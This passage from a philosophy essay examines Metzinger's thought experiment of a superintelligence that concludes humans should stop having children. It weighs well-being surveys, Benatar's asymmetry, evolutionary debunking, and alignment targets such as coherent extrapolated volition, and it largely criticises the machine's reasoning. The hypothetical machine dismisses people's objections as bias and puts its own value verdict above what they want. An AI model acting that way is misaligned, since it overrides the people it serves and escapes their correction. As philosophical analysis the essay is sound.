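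Researchers have tried to locate the neutral point by asking people where it lies. The 128 participants in a pilot study by the Happier Lives Institute, a well-being research organisation, on average placed the point between satisfied and dissatisfied at 5.3 out of 10. MacAskill has suggested that a life becomes worth living much lower, perhaps at step 1 or 2. Calculations from the distribution of answers for 2005 to 2011 that Contestabile prints show that this difference greatly changes the result. The last column below gives the weight that suffering would need, relative to happiness, for humanity's total to become negative.

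| Neutral point | Share of people below it | Weight at which the total becomes negative |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (top of MacAskill's range) | 4% | about 57 |
| 5 (middle of the ladder) | 31% | about 1.5 |
| 5.3 (average answer in the pilot study) | 57% | just over 1 |

These figures depend on the assumption that every step of the ladder is the same size, which nobody has established. They also exaggerate the pilot study's result, because the 26 per cent of people who answered "5" all fall just below a neutral point of 5.3. But they show that the same answers can support very different conclusions depending on where the neutral point lies, which the survey did not measure.

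Contestabile thinks MacAskill and the pilot study were looking for different neutral points. The hedonic neutral point is where happiness and suffering balance, and the existential one is where a person is indifferent between existing and not existing. A man with chronic pain may have more suffering than happiness but still want to live, so his existential point is lower than his hedonic one. Contestabile concludes that a life on step 3 can contain more suffering than happiness even if the person living it would not give it up.

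Metzinger's machine has to use the hedonic point, because its claim is about the balance of good and bad experience. Existence bias also gives him a reason to distrust the existential point, since the people who help to locate it are already alive and attached to life. But the man with chronic pain may want to live because he is raising a son or finishing a book. If such things have value apart from how they feel, his preference is not a mistake, and the hedonic point is too high a threshold for a life worth living.

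Contestabile finds more happiness than suffering in the ladder data when he weights them equally. When he gives suffering 1.5 to 3 times the weight of happiness, it makes up 58.6 per cent of the total. He takes these weights from *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola et al., 2022), an experimental study whose participants wanted more happy than unhappy people before they would call a population's welfare positive overall. His case therefore depends on how much weight suffering deserves, and his calculation provides no evidence of the unnoticed suffering that the machine claims to have discovered.

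### What averages leave out

All these studies miss some of the people who suffer most. In *Negative Utilitarianism and Buddhist Intuition*, Contestabile (2014) points out that people who are dying or in the middle of a war, a stroke or a serious accident do not fill in questionnaires about life satisfaction. The Gallup poll also excludes children under 15. In his later paper, Contestabile lists groups that such polls tend to miss, including the homeless, the very poor, refugees and people with severe illnesses. The groups add up to about 2.5 billion people, but that total counts many people more than once. He does not know how unhappy these people are or how many of them the polls miss, so he cites the groups only to argue that his estimate is cautious.

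A study can also miss extreme pain in people who do take part. Suppose each participant has one hour of agony a year, from a kidney stone for example. A two-week study has about a 4 per cent chance of including that hour, and with seven signals spread over a 16-hour day, less than half of such hours would contain a signal. Fewer than one participant in fifty would get a signal during the agony, and that person would probably not answer it. In the study with 10,667 reports, participants missed about 17 per cent of the signals, and nobody knows how often they were in pain or enjoying themselves at those moments.

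Rarity alone would not distort an average, because a large enough sample catches rare events in proportion. The scale causes more distortion, because on one that stops at 4, the worst agony a person has ever felt scores the same as any other pain she feels "to a large extent". *Developments in the measurement of subjective well-being* (Kahneman and Krueger, 2006) discusses the U-index, the share of time that people spend in an unpleasant state. This measure avoids comparing one person's 6 with another's, but it counts an hour of torture and an hour of boredom equally.

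This helps a pessimist who thinks that a few terrible hours can outweigh years of contentment. It helps Metzinger less, because he says that human suffering is rarely dramatic and that most of it occurs in ordinary moments, which these studies sample well. A machine that concluded that almost every life is negative could not base that conclusion on kidney stones, because many people never have one.

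### Existence bias and the craving for existence

Metzinger distrusts the surveys mainly because of existence bias, which he calls our deepest cognitive bias. Psychologists had already used the phrase for a tendency to favour things simply because they exist. Metzinger uses it for a much stronger tendency, in which people who are uncertain what to do choose whatever keeps them alive, even if this is irrational. He attributes this to natural selection, which weeded out people inclined to choose differently.

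Metzinger's idea combines a drive to survive with a distortion of judgment. The drive certainly exists, but a strong urge to survive does not show that a person's opinion of her life is wrong. Someone can cling to a life that she openly calls miserable, in which case the drive has not distorted her judgment. To discredit the surveys, Metzinger has to show that the drive also makes people think their lives are better than they are.

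He tries to do this with a hypothesis he calls "narrative self-deception". He suggests that if people noticed how many of their moments were unpleasant, they might become paralysed and stop having children. Evolution may therefore have favoured minds that hide this from people. When the present becomes boring or painful, such a mind automatically turns to a better story about a longer period. For example, a woman stuck in a traffic jam thinks of her promotion, and a student surprised by his low score thinks of his contribution to knowledge.

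Metzinger says that this is speculative. One objection is that hunger, fear and sexual desire are enough to keep an animal alive and reproducing. Mice breed very successfully, though they presumably have no opinion on whether life is worth living. Self-deception would become useful only in a species that could add up its experiences and act on the total. Humans can do that, but they had the older drives first, and those drives may have been strong enough to keep them reproducing whatever the total was. Evolution could also have motivated a thinking animal to survive and reproduce by making its life fairly pleasant.

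Metzinger links existence bias with *bhava-tanhā*, the craving for existence, which the Buddha taught was a cause of suffering. The comparison supports the claim that people crave existence and that the craving makes them unhappy. It gives less support to the machine's conclusion, because early Buddhist texts also list the craving for *non*-existence among the causes of suffering. *Dukkha*, the word usually translated as "suffering", also covers milder dissatisfaction. A listener who wishes a concert had not ended experiences *dukkha*, but she may not regret having gone.

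Psychologists have good evidence that people misremember their feelings. *Measuring affect dynamics* reports that the most intense and the last moments of an experience have too much influence on how people rate it afterwards. Answers to general questions about well-being also depend on what is on a person's mind, so asking about politics first can change them. Neither error always makes life look better. A holiday with thirteen good days and a miserable journey home may seem worse in memory than it was. People also tend to think that they are less likely than others to fall ill or get divorced, but this optimism about the future does not show that they are wrong when they report feeling cheerful now.

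Studies that ask people about their experiences as they happen avoid most errors of memory. Metzinger's own pilot study used this method, and it supports his view only if the students' reports about the last few seconds were reasonably accurate. He therefore cannot easily accept students' reports that a moment was not worth reliving while dismissing reports that they feel happy.

### The negative welfare hypothesis

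The negative welfare hypothesis, which Contestabile set out in 2014, holds that no world has positive total welfare and that evolution makes matters worse. According to the hypothesis, as animals became capable of more intense feelings, their suffering increased faster than their happiness, so the average human is worse off than the average animal.

Contestabile offers several arguments for this. Creatures with intense feelings become more attached to life and suffer more from its passing. As their surroundings become more complicated, so do their desires, which are then harder to satisfy. Technology makes people more comfortable but exposes them to new dangers. Most individuals in a population may also be happy only temporarily, because in times of plenty the population grows until hunger returns. He compares happiness in general to heroin, which a few users can manage but which harms most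 of them more than it helps in the long run.

These are reasons suffering might grow, but several of them apply equally to happiness. Someone who can be heartbroken can also be in love, and a person with complicated desires has more ways to satisfy them than a lizard does. Contestabile needs to show that suffering grows faster than happiness, but he gives no measurements of either. The heroin comparison assumes what he has to prove. Doctors know that heroin does harm because they can compare addicts with people who do not take it, but they have nobody outside life to compare with the living.

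Contestabile claims only that the correct way to weigh suffering against happiness is uncertain, and he calls his view a hypothesis. Metzinger's story presents that view as something the machine "has discovered".

### Does evolution discredit the love of life?

Metzinger's argument resembles an evolutionary debunking argument. *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) illustrates this kind of argument with a man who believes baobab trees are native to Australia, then learns that someone gave him a pill designed to make him believe it. His belief might still be true, but he no longer has any justification for it. In a debunking argument, natural selection plays the role of the pill. It shaped some of our values by favouring whatever helped our ancestors to reproduce, whether or not it was true, so those values are unjustified.

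Such an argument removes a reason for believing something without giving a reason to believe the opposite. The man would be making a new mistake if he concluded that baobabs are *not* native to Australia. Likewise, if evolution would have made people love life however bad it was, their love of life is poor evidence that life is good, but it does not follow that life is bad. The machine still needs independent evidence that almost every life is negative, and Metzinger stipulates that it has this evidence.

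Debunking also works differently on facts and on values. "I was happy for most of today" is a claim about a person's experience, and evolution could have made her bad at judging it. "It is good that I am alive" is a value judgment. Metzinger thinks such judgments are neither true nor false, so he cannot object that evolution made people get this one wrong. Dale and Saad show that a debunking argument can still matter to someone who thinks morality depends on human attitudes. Suppose that what is right is whatever people would accept after reflecting with full information. If learning about evolution would make them give up a value on reflection, that counts against the value.

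It is far from clear whether people would give up their love of life if they learned where it came from. Most parents who learn that hormones helped them bond with their baby do not love the baby any less. Metzinger predicts that most people would never accept the machine's insight, but he attributes this to their bias. He would have to describe a kind of reflection that removes this bias without assuming that anyone who still loves life has not reflected enough.

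A more awkward problem for Metzinger is that pain evolved too. An animal that ignores a predator may die at once, while one that ignores a ripe berry can usually find another. Natural selection would therefore tend to make pain feel more urgent than pleasure, even if pain doesn't matter more. This explains the urgency of suffering at least as well as natural selection explains the love of life, so if an evolutionary origin discredits one, it would seem to discredit the other. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2023) includes a chapter replying to this objection.

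Metzinger's best reply is that the urgency of pain is part of the experience itself. A burn hurts just as much after its victim learns why pain evolved. The love of life, by contrast, includes a judgment about a whole life, and a person making that judgment does not have most of her life in mind. Natural selection would also tend to make the judgment less reliable than the feeling of pain, because an animal has to tell which foods make it sick but can reproduce perfectly well with a mistaken view of its life as a whole.

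This reply is reasonable, but it protects pleasure from debunking too. A swim on a hot day feels no less delightful to someone who knows why bodies need cooling. The reply doesn't protect the moral intuition that relieving suffering takes priority over creating happiness, since that is a judgment about how much different experiences matter. The machine relies on this intuition when it concludes that minimising suffering is our highest value. If it sets aside every judgment with a suspicious evolutionary history, it is left with many painful and many pleasant experiences and no way to weigh them against each other.

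Dale and Saad consider what a powerful AI should do when it meets a debunking argument, though they do not discuss Metzinger's scenario. They recommend that it err on the side of changing its values too little, because a wrong response could make almost any safe system dangerous, while a correct one would not make a dangerous system safe. They propose giving power to a "parliament" of AI systems with different outlooks, which could act only when most or all of its members agreed. To test the parliament, researchers might fabricate evidence that people think premature death is bad only because of how they evolved. They would then have it vote on whether to kill a person for a slightly larger budget, without revealing that the person was hypothetical. The parliament would pass if at least one member voted against the killing.

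Dale and Saad assume that people can later correct a failure to act. An anti-natalist could object that nobody can undo the births that take place in the meantime. If nearly every life is bad, a machine that waits a century to be sure allows billions of bad lives to begin. But if the machine is wrong and everyone takes its advice, nobody will be left to correct the mistake.

### Could anything count against the claim?

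A claim that explains away all contrary testimony risks being empty. Metzinger can attribute people's reports of happiness to existence bias, and he can dismiss their objections as confabulation, as he did with his students. Zapffe's theory that contented people are repressing their panic had the same defect.

People can discover a bias even if everyone has it. In one optical illusion, two equal lines look unequal because one has arrowheads pointing outwards and the other has them pointing inwards. Almost everyone who grew up in a modern city sees the difference, even after learning the truth, but anybody with a ruler can show that the lines are equal. Metzinger needs a similarly independent test, so his best reply is that researchers can test predictions about existence bias without relying on people's overall judgments of life.

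To test whether people underestimate their suffering, researchers could ask them to predict how much of the coming week they would want to skip, then signal them at random times and ask whether they would skip that moment. If people consistently predicted far too little, this would be evidence of the kind of self-deception that Metzinger describes. His students' surprise points in this direction, but he gives no figures for what they had expected. If people predicted the amount correctly or guessed too high, that would count against his hypothesis.

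Some evidence suggests that people's judgments of their lives are fairly close to how they feel from moment to moment. Killingsworth found that the activities people associate with a satisfying life are largely the same ones that make them happy while they are doing them. This makes it harder to believe that people's satisfaction is just a story they tell themselves. It does not rule out a constant error, however, because ratings that are always too high by the same amount would still rise and fall with how people feel.

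Differences between people would provide another test. If the bias exists to keep people alive until they have had children, it might weaken in old age, and people with little fear of death might describe their days as worse than others do. Training people to observe their experience closely could also help, because Metzinger thinks that anyone who looks inward carefully will find that truly neutral moments are rare. If he is right, people who receive this training should begin to report more moments of slight discomfort. More reports of slight pleasure would count against him, although the training can also change the moods it is supposed to reveal.

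The surveys suggest that people are not hiding as much as Metzinger fears. Participants in the skipping survey were willing to say that they would rather not experience 40 per cent of their lives, and more than a tenth gave answers that made their lives negative on balance. Real suffering would have to be about 1.7 times what people reported to bring the average participant down to zero, which is not an outlandish error. But the machine says that almost nobody reaches zero, so the error would have to be much larger for the happier participants, including those who would skip hardly anything.

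## From suffering to not being born

Even if Metzinger's machine is right that lives hold far more suffering than the people living them believe, it still needs a premise about value to conclude that nobody else should be born. It could give suffering extra weight when adding up the good and bad in a life. Or it could follow David Benatar, who argues that happiness, however great, never makes coming into existence better than never existing.

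### Giving suffering more weight

A life with 60 units of happiness and 40 of suffering is worth 60 − 40*w* if each unit of suffering counts *w* times as much as a unit of happiness. Its value is +20 if happiness and suffering count equally, 0 at a weight of 1.5, and −20 at a weight of 2. A life's value turns negative when *w* exceeds its happiness divided by its suffering, so a life with 90 units of happiness and 10 of suffering does not turn negative until *w* passes 9.

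This argument depends heavily on the data. Someone who sets *w* at 2 should regret the first birth and welcome the second. To condemn nearly all births, the machine must show that nearly all lives fall below zero, by finding that they contain a lot of suffering, by weighting suffering heavily, or both. If it discovers that the 40 units of suffering were really 50, the life falls to zero at a weight of 1.2 instead of 1.5. People who heard only the verdict could not tell how much of it came from new facts and how much from the weight.

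Adding up lives also lets some people's happiness make up for other people's misery. Suppose 90 out of 100 possible people would have lives worth +20 and the other ten would have lives worth −50. The total is +1,300, which favours creating all of them. An anti-natalist can object that the happiness of the 90 does nothing for the ten, but this objection is about fairness between people, and no value of *w* expresses it.

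Metzinger asks whether the machine would consider non-existence the best state of affairs or only the lesser evil. If *w* is a fixed number, non-existence can only be the lesser evil, because an empty world scores zero, which is better than a bad life but worse than a good one. With *w* at 2, the machine would have to welcome the 60/40 life if people raised its happiness from 60 to 90. The machine's conclusion depends on the data unless avoiding suffering takes absolute priority, in which case the data hardly matter because no amount of joy could make up for a headache.

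### Benatar's table

Benatar, a South African philosopher, first published his argument in 1997 and developed it in his book *Better Never to Have Been* (2006). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy classifies it as a "philanthropic" argument, meaning that it concerns harm to the person created. Benatar compares a scenario in which a person, X, exists with one in which X never exists. He uses "pain" and "pleasure" to mean harms and benefits of every kind.

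| | X exists | X never exists |
|---|---|---|
| **Pain** | (1) Present: bad | (3) Absent: good, even if nobody enjoys its absence |
| **Pleasure** | (2) Present: good | (4) Absent: not bad, because there is nobody to miss it |

In *Every Conceivable Harm*, a 2012 reply to his critics, Benatar explains that the verdicts on the right are comparisons. Absent pain is "good" in the sense that it is better than the pain in X's life, and absent pleasure is "not bad" because it is no worse than the pleasure in X's life. Never existing therefore has an advantage in the first row, and existing has no advantage in the second. Benatar concludes that coming into existence is always a harm.

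Benatar accepts that this holds even for a life of pure bliss spoiled by a single pinprick. The philosopher David Boonin imagined a "Lucky Child" who experiences a million units of pleasure and only 100 of pain. If the machine multiplied suffering by a weight *w*, it would call this life good unless *w* was above 10,000. Benatar replies that the child may be lucky compared with other children but is still not lucky enough. The machine could agree with him without surveying lives, since it would only need to observe that every life contains some pain.

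Benatar considers the asymmetry a fundamental moral truth, but he also argues that it best explains four judgments that most people already make:

- We have a duty not to create people who would be miserable, but no duty to create people who would be happy.
- It is strange to have a child in order to benefit that child, but not strange to avoid having one because the child would suffer.
- Parents can regret, for a suffering child's sake, that they had her. Nobody can regret, for the sake of a happy child they never had, that they didn't have him.
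- We are rightly sad about people who suffer in distant places, but we need not mourn the happy people who might have lived on an uninhabited island.

The first judgment is probably the hardest to give up. A couple who know that any child of theirs would live for two years in agony have a strong reason not to conceive, but a couple who can count on having happy children do nothing wrong by choosing not to have any.

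### How great a harm?

Benatar admits that the asymmetry alone does not yield anti-natalism, because it does not show how bad it is to come into existence. The harm could be as minor as a pinprick. *David Benatarʼs Argument from Asymmetry* (Hallich 2022), a qualified defence, also leaves open whether the harm is minor or grave. Benatar tries to show that it is grave with what he calls the quality-of-life argument, which again depends on the data.

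Benatar first argues that people judge their own lives unreliably. They remember and expect too much good, they get used to misfortunes until they hardly notice them, and they compare themselves with others, so they overlook hardships that everyone shares. He then lists the bad things that such judgments miss, and concludes that most lives are much worse than people think. Metzinger similarly distrusts happy people, though Benatar relies more on published psychology and less on a hidden drive to exist.

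Benatar's last step is an argument from risk, which does not depend on people being wrong about their own lives. Any child may suffer terribly, so he compares having children to Russian roulette with the gun pointed at the child. His critic Brooke Alan Trisel took comfort from a World Health Organization study in which 78 per cent of primary care patients had not had persistent pain in the previous year. Benatar answers that the lifetime risk is much higher than the 22 per cent who had such pain that year. He also asks how many people escape severe pain, assault, serious disease and early death altogether.

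Benatar is right that one good year proves little. But the best result in Russian roulette is that nothing happens, whereas a birth may lead to eighty years that the child is glad to have. Whether the risk is acceptable depends on how much a small chance of disaster counts against a large chance of a good life. Benatar can avoid that question only if his asymmetry is sound, in which case, as he puts it, the gun is fully loaded. In a later book he also argued that human lives lack any cosmic meaning, a claim that no record of pleasures and pains could confirm (Klampfer 2024, *Miserable, Meaningless Lives and Unwelcome Deaths*).

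### From urgency to value

Metzinger's machine starts from the urgency asymmetry rather than from a weight or Benatar's table. This is the claim that people feel a stronger need for change when they suffer than when they are happy, and that suffering threatens their sense of self. The claim is about how suffering feels. A woman who badly needs the toilet during the last act of an opera feels an urgent need for change and no urgency about the music, but she may still think the music mattered more. Benatar's argument would be just as strong if pleasure felt as urgent as pain. It also counts a pinprick against existence, although a pinprick threatens nobody's sense of self.

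The machine therefore needs a premise that connects urgency with value. It could treat urgency as part of what makes suffering bad, so that an urgent pain counts as more units of suffering than a dull one. That seems reasonable, but it changes the 40 in the formula, not *w*. If the machine then also raised *w* because suffering is urgent, it would count urgency twice.

It could instead adopt the principle that the more strongly an experience makes someone want it to end, the more morally important it is to prevent that experience. This would raise *w*. But this is a value judgment, and someone could accept every finding about how pain feels and still reject the principle without contradiction.

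Even this principle would not be enough to lead the machine to anti-natalism. Pain is a reason to stop that pain, which morphine can do. Before conception nobody is in pain, so that reason does not exist yet.

### Whose interest?

The machine gets from suffering to not being born by appealing to interests. It decides that never existing would better serve people and other self-conscious creatures yet to be born, and Metzinger calls this their "own best interest". The German version (Metzinger 2017) has *im eigentlichen Interesse*, roughly "in the real interest". Both phrases suit someone who fails to see what is good for him. People who never exist have no interests to misjudge, so if everyone follows the machine's advice, there will be no future people whose interests it served. A future person who is going to exist will have interests, but by then it will be too late for her never to have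 lived.

The machine also knows that nobody can suffer from not existing. This supports Benatar's fourth cell, since nobody misses the absent pleasures. But it doesn't support his third, since nobody enjoys the absence of pain either. By itself, this fact suggests that never existing is neither good nor bad for anyone.

*Benatar's Anti-Natalism* (Piller, 2022) discusses an argument by the philosopher John Broome that would rule out saying that living is better or worse for someone than never having lived. If it were better for a woman to live than never to have lived, then never living would have been worse for her. But if she had never lived, there would have been no "her" for it to be worse for. The same argument counts against the machine'sView that never living would have been better for her, because there would have been nobody who was better off.

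Benatar replies that we can compare two possible worlds by the interests of a person who exists in only one of them. People talk in a similar way when they say that a man dying in agony would be better off dead, without supposing that death will improve his condition. Piller objects that, on Benatar's view, if his house burned down it would be bad for the third child he never had, which is absurd. Benatar has a fairly good answer to this, because the comparison is between a fire and no fire in a family with two children, and the third child exists in neither world.

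Piller's main objection is more damaging. He thinks that someone who exists can compare her life with never having lived, but that if she had never existed, nothing would have been better or worse for her. He then argues that Benatar changes his standard halfway through his table. Benatar judges pain by the interests of X, who exists and would be better off without it, but he judges pleasure on the assumption that X does not exist, so its absence is no loss to anybody.

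Someone could just as well change standards the other way and argue that a life of constant torture, relieved by one good ice cream, is better than no life. The ice cream is good for the person who exists, and if she had never existed, she would not have been there to benefit from escaping the torture. Piller rejects both arguments because they judge pain and pleasure by different standards.

If the machine keeps to a single standard, its sentence about interests can still make sense as the claim that anyone who came into existence would have a life worse for them than no life. But then their pleasures count as well as their pains, so the machine needs the formula again, which requires both data and a weight.

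### Is missing happiness a loss?

Elizabeth Harman, another critic of Benatar, argued that if the absence of pain is good for a person who never exists, the absence of pleasure should be bad for that person. In a passage that Piller quotes, Benatar replied that we could say this without contradiction but should not, because we would then have to give up the everyday judgments that his asymmetry explains. His reply therefore depends largely on whether those judgments are correct and his asymmetry is the best explanation of them.

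On a fully symmetric view, the absence of happiness is a loss just as the absence of suffering is a gain. Creating someone with a 60/40 life would then be good if *w* were below 1.5. The drawback of this view is that everyone would have some reason to create happy people, and something to regret when they did not. Benatar tries to make the view look absurd by imagining "shmersons", creatures who would get great pleasure from putting their fingers in their ears. He asks whether the world is really worse without them.

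Most people will say no. But a fair test would also include shmersons whose ears ached all their lives. Few people count the absence of such creatures as a good thing about the universe, though Benatar's third cell implies that it is. His island example has the same weakness, because it compares suffering that exists with happiness that does not. If people feel neither relief that nobody is in agony on the island nor sorrow that nobody is happy there, their feelings are symmetrical. Benatar could answer that people would, if asked, call it good that nobody is in agony there, but some of them might also call it a pity that nobody is enjoying the beach.

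Other critics accept some or all of the everyday judgments but explain them differently. David Spurrett is more sceptical of these judgments, and points out that many religious people and nationalists believe in a duty to have children. Benatar calls this flippant, because they believe in having children for the sake of God or the nation, not for the children's own sake. Thaddeus Metz proposes that it is permissible to start a life only if it would be worth continuing. Benatar thinks this merely restates the first judgment.

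Harman suggests that our reasons not to cause suffering are stronger than our reasons to cause happiness. Draper (2023), in *Benatar and Beyond*, finds this incomplete. We have a much stronger reason to give an existing person decades of happiness, for instance by saving her life, than to create a new person who would enjoy just as many. Harman's suggestion does not explain why, because the benefit is happiness in both cases. Benatar can say that only the existing person would be deprived without it.

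Rivka Weinberg, who sympathises with Benatar's conclusion, argues that people have obligations only to those who do or will exist. A couple who create a miserable child have treated that child badly, but if a couple fail to create a happy child, there is nobody they have treated badly. Benatar objects that she looks only at what happens when people break a supposed duty. If the second couple did have the happy child, a real person would benefit, and he sees no reason to ignore that.

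One natural explanation is that when people break a duty to someone, that person can complain. A miserable child can complain about having been created, but a happy child who was never conceived cannot complain. Piller defends an explanation of this kind. He adds that anti-natalists are badly placed to explain the judgment that people may create happy lives but not miserable ones, since anti-natalists forbid both. Benatar would reply that the happy lives people have in mind are not as good as they suppose.

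This explanation may not cover all four judgments. Benatar insists that a rival explanation must, and claims that a single explanation would be better than several separate ones. Philosophers are still attacking that reasoning two decades after his book appeared, as in Fumitake Yoshizawa's 2025 paper *The Wrong Inference to the Best Explanation for Anti-Natalism*. But simplicity has limited value here. If a single principle implies that being created harmed the Lucky Child, several separate principles may be easier to believe.

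### Granting Benatar the table

Some critics accept all four cells of Benatar's table but resist his conclusion. Metz and Aaron Smuts think the sizes of the benefits and harms must matter. Suppose X would have 9 units of pleasure and 2 of pain. Existence scores +7, while non-existence scores +2 for the avoided pain and nothing for the absent pleasure, so existence is better.

Benatar replies that these numbers misrepresent the fourth cell. If pleasure scores 9 and its absence scores 0, pleasure has an advantage over its absence, which he denies. He gives the example of Sick, who often falls ill but recovers quickly, and Healthy, who cannot recover quickly but never falls ill. The capacity for quick recovery is good for Sick, but Healthy is no worse off without it.

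The reply is fair, but the illustration does not help much. Recovering quickly is useful only because it limits the harm of being ill, so at best it returns Sick to where Healthy already was. Happiness can do more than relieve pain. A week by the sea can be worth having even for someone who already felt perfectly well.

Draper agrees with Benatar about the table but not about what follows from it. She suggests that pain is bad whether or not the sufferer ever exists, so its absence is always better, while pleasure has value only if the person exists at some time. Suppose Jane would have a very happy life. By the standard that applies if she exists, her life is better than never existing. By the standard that applies if she never exists, her pleasure has no value and never existing is better. Draper thinks that we cannot favour one standard over the other, so Jane's existence and non-existence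 are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good.

If Draper is right, the machine cannot claim that non-existence is in Jane's best interest. Benatar could answer that both standards count pain as bad, so we should use only the part they share. Draper rejects this partly because it conflicts with the common-sense judgment that a very good life is not worse than none. That will not persuade Benatar, who thinks common sense is wrong about this. Draper's argument still shows that someone can accept all four cells without accepting his conclusion.

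The table also applies to other animals, since even a mouse can feel a pinprick. Anti-natalists now disagree sharply about whether humans ought to prevent wild animals from being born. Benatar has called the idea hubris because humanity has a poor record of reducing suffering. A superintelligence would not share that record, so it would need some other reason not to prevent those births.

### What data could settle

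To give suffering extra weight, the machine would have to find out by observation how much happiness and suffering lives contain, how badly people misjudge the amounts, and how likely a new child is to meet with disaster. It could also learn whether suffering feels more urgent than happiness, and how many people would still agree with Benatar's everyday judgments after thinking about them. Benatar's claim that existence is always a harm requires only the observation that every life contains some pain, but his claim that the harm is serious requires much more evidence.

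Data cannot settle how much suffering should count against happiness, or whether the urgency of suffering gives it extra moral weight. It also cannot settle whether one person's joy can make up for another's misery, or whether the absence of happiness is a loss when nobody misses it. Two observers who agreed about every pleasure and pain in history could still disagree about whether a life split 60/40 between happiness and suffering was worth starting.

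More data would help if, as Metzinger thinks, the machine only has to work out which answers fit people's own values. But it would then have to accept the result. If most people would still choose to start the 60/40 life, knowing everything the machine knows about it, their values would not support a weight above 1.5.

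## When a machine works out our values and we reject the result

If most people went on having children after hearing its evidence, Metzinger's machine would attribute their choice to existence bias and still conclude that, deep down, they care most about minimising suffering. Metzinger stipulates that the story involves no alignment failure, though it could look like one, since people build a machine to serve them and it recommends that they die out. Whether this stipulation is justified depends on what the machine was supposed to be aligned with.

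### Aligned with what?

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel lists six things an AI could follow: people's instructions, their intentions, the preferences their behaviour reveals, the preferences they would have if they were informed and rational, their interests, and moral values.

| An AI aligned with... | does... | In Metzinger's story |
|---|---|---|
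| its makers' instructions | what they told it to do, in the sense they meant | Yes, by stipulation |
| what people want now | what their choices and words show they want | No, most people would fight the result |
| what they would want on reflection | what they would want if they knew more and thought better | The machine claims so, but most people never agree |
| what is good for them | what makes their lives go well, whether they want it or not | The machine claims so on behalf of future beings |
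| what is morally right | what it ought to do | Metzinger denies that there are moral facts to match |

*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of the field, found that researchers often blur these differences by using "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably.

King Midas, who asked Silenus what was best for human beings, also wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. He got exactly what he asked for, and Gabriel uses him to illustrate the danger of a machine that takes instructions literally. Metzinger rules out this danger, but the machine in his story starts out aiming to maximise happiness and ends up aiming to minimise suffering. An engineer who gave it the first aim could fairly complain that she had not intended the second, unless she had also meant the machine to correct her.

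The superintelligence's conclusion clearly conflicts with what people want now, but this alone does not make it an alignment failure. Gabriel points out that people want things that harm them and sometimes want to harm others. They also adapt their wishes to their circumstances, so someone who has always been poor may have learned to hope for very little. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that aligning an AI with people's revealed preferences is not enough. Metzinger in effect claims that all of humanity has adapted to a bad situation. However, we can see what poor people want once they are better off, and we have no such comparison for humanity as a whole.

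The machine's advice also probably would not be good for the people who hear it. According to Gabriel, most accounts of well-being include goods such as health, security, autonomy and social relationships. A couple who gave up having children would miss out on a relationship they wanted, and the last generation would grow old with nobody younger to look after them. The machine's appeal to the interests of future beings does not help its case, since those beings would never exist.

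Gabriel argues that in practice, aligning an AI with morality could only mean aligning it with beliefs about what is right. The machine's conclusion is badly wrong by the moral beliefs of nearly every society. Since Metzinger is a moral anti-realist, his best case for calling the machine aligned is that people would agree with it if they reflected properly.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed building an AI around what people would want on reflection. He begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Fred would ask for box B if he knew, so in one sense he already wants box B. Yudkowsky calls this Fred's volition.

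The AI would extrapolate humanity's volition by working out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. It would then look for coherence, meaning strong agreement among these improved people without strong opposition. A clear, strong wish held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 per cent.

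The condition about the people we wish we were can change the result greatly. Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve and tells himself that Steve is a danger to others. In fact he hates Steve, though he believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill. With less hatred he would be horrified by his plan, so Yudkowsky does not count the murder as part of Fred's volition. Metzinger's machine treats the love of life much as Yudkowsky treats Fred's hatred. The cases differ because Fred already disapproves of acting out of hatred, while few people disapprove of having children out of love for life.

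Yudkowsky also measures how far an extrapolation has gone by how hard the result would be to explain to the person today. Fred would readily agree with a short-distance extrapolation, would need a long education before a medium-distance one seemed obvious, and would find a long-distance one incomprehensible. The anti-natalist verdict does not fit anywhere on this scale, because people in the story can understand it and still reject it. Between friends, Yudkowsky thinks, nobody can claim to be following Fred's volition if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, but Yudkowsky says different precautions apply to machines.

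One of those precautions is that the AI should listen to warnings from our distant future selves more readily than to their positive commands. If they valued cheesecake enormously for reasons we could not grasp, the AI should not fill our lives with cheesecake, though it might stop us from destroying the cheesecake we had. "Stop having children" sounds like a warning, but Yudkowsky also wanted an AI to require more agreement the more narrowly it steered the future, and universal childlessness leaves humanity with only one future. Later in the same essay he made these rules optional, because they might make the programmers' first mistakes too hard to undo.

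Yudkowsky kept the rule that an AI should not guess when people's extrapolated wishes are too chaotic. It should instead leave the question open, ask a programmer or shut down safely. People's extrapolated wishes about births seem likely to be chaotic. Vinding (2018), in *Is AI Alignment Possible?*, argues that people disagree about values more than is usually admitted, and gives the ideal size of the future population as one example. Benatar puts it at zero, while many classical utilitarians think it should be very large. Unless nearly everyone came to agree with Benatar on reflection, a machine that followed Yudkowsky's plan would not recommend extinction.

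### Seven Armstrongs

Stuart Armstrong (2013), in *Mahatma Armstrong*, worries that reflection could bring someone round to almost anything. He says that he does not trust even his own extrapolated volition, and describes how it might develop:

1. Armstrong 1 wants to be more altruistic and to value other people more.
2. Armstrong 2 makes himself perfectly altruistic towards humans and begins to care more about animals.
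3. Armstrong 3 cannot see why humans should count for more than animals, so he values all sentient creatures equally.
4. Armstrong 4 finds the boundary of sentience unclear and extends his concern to all living things.
5. Armstrong 5 finds the boundary of life unclear too, because of viruses, and decides to value everything worthwhile, including art and beauty.
6. Armstrong 6 reasons that there is beauty in everything, so he values everything.
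7. Armstrong 7 is distressed that animals eat one another and destroy valuable rocks. He decides to try to destroy all life and preserve the remaining objects in a world of stasis.

Armstrong adds that he might equally have ended up as a negative utilitarian. He claims only that such a drift is possible, and he wants to keep his initial values if the later ones conflict with them greatly. An imaginary opponent protests that Armstrong 7 lies at the end of a path that Armstrong wanted to follow. Armstrong replies that now he knows where it leads, he will take a different one, even if he has to learn less or be less altruistic. He does not favor Armstrong 7's values for having developed from his own, since torture could also make him accept any values.

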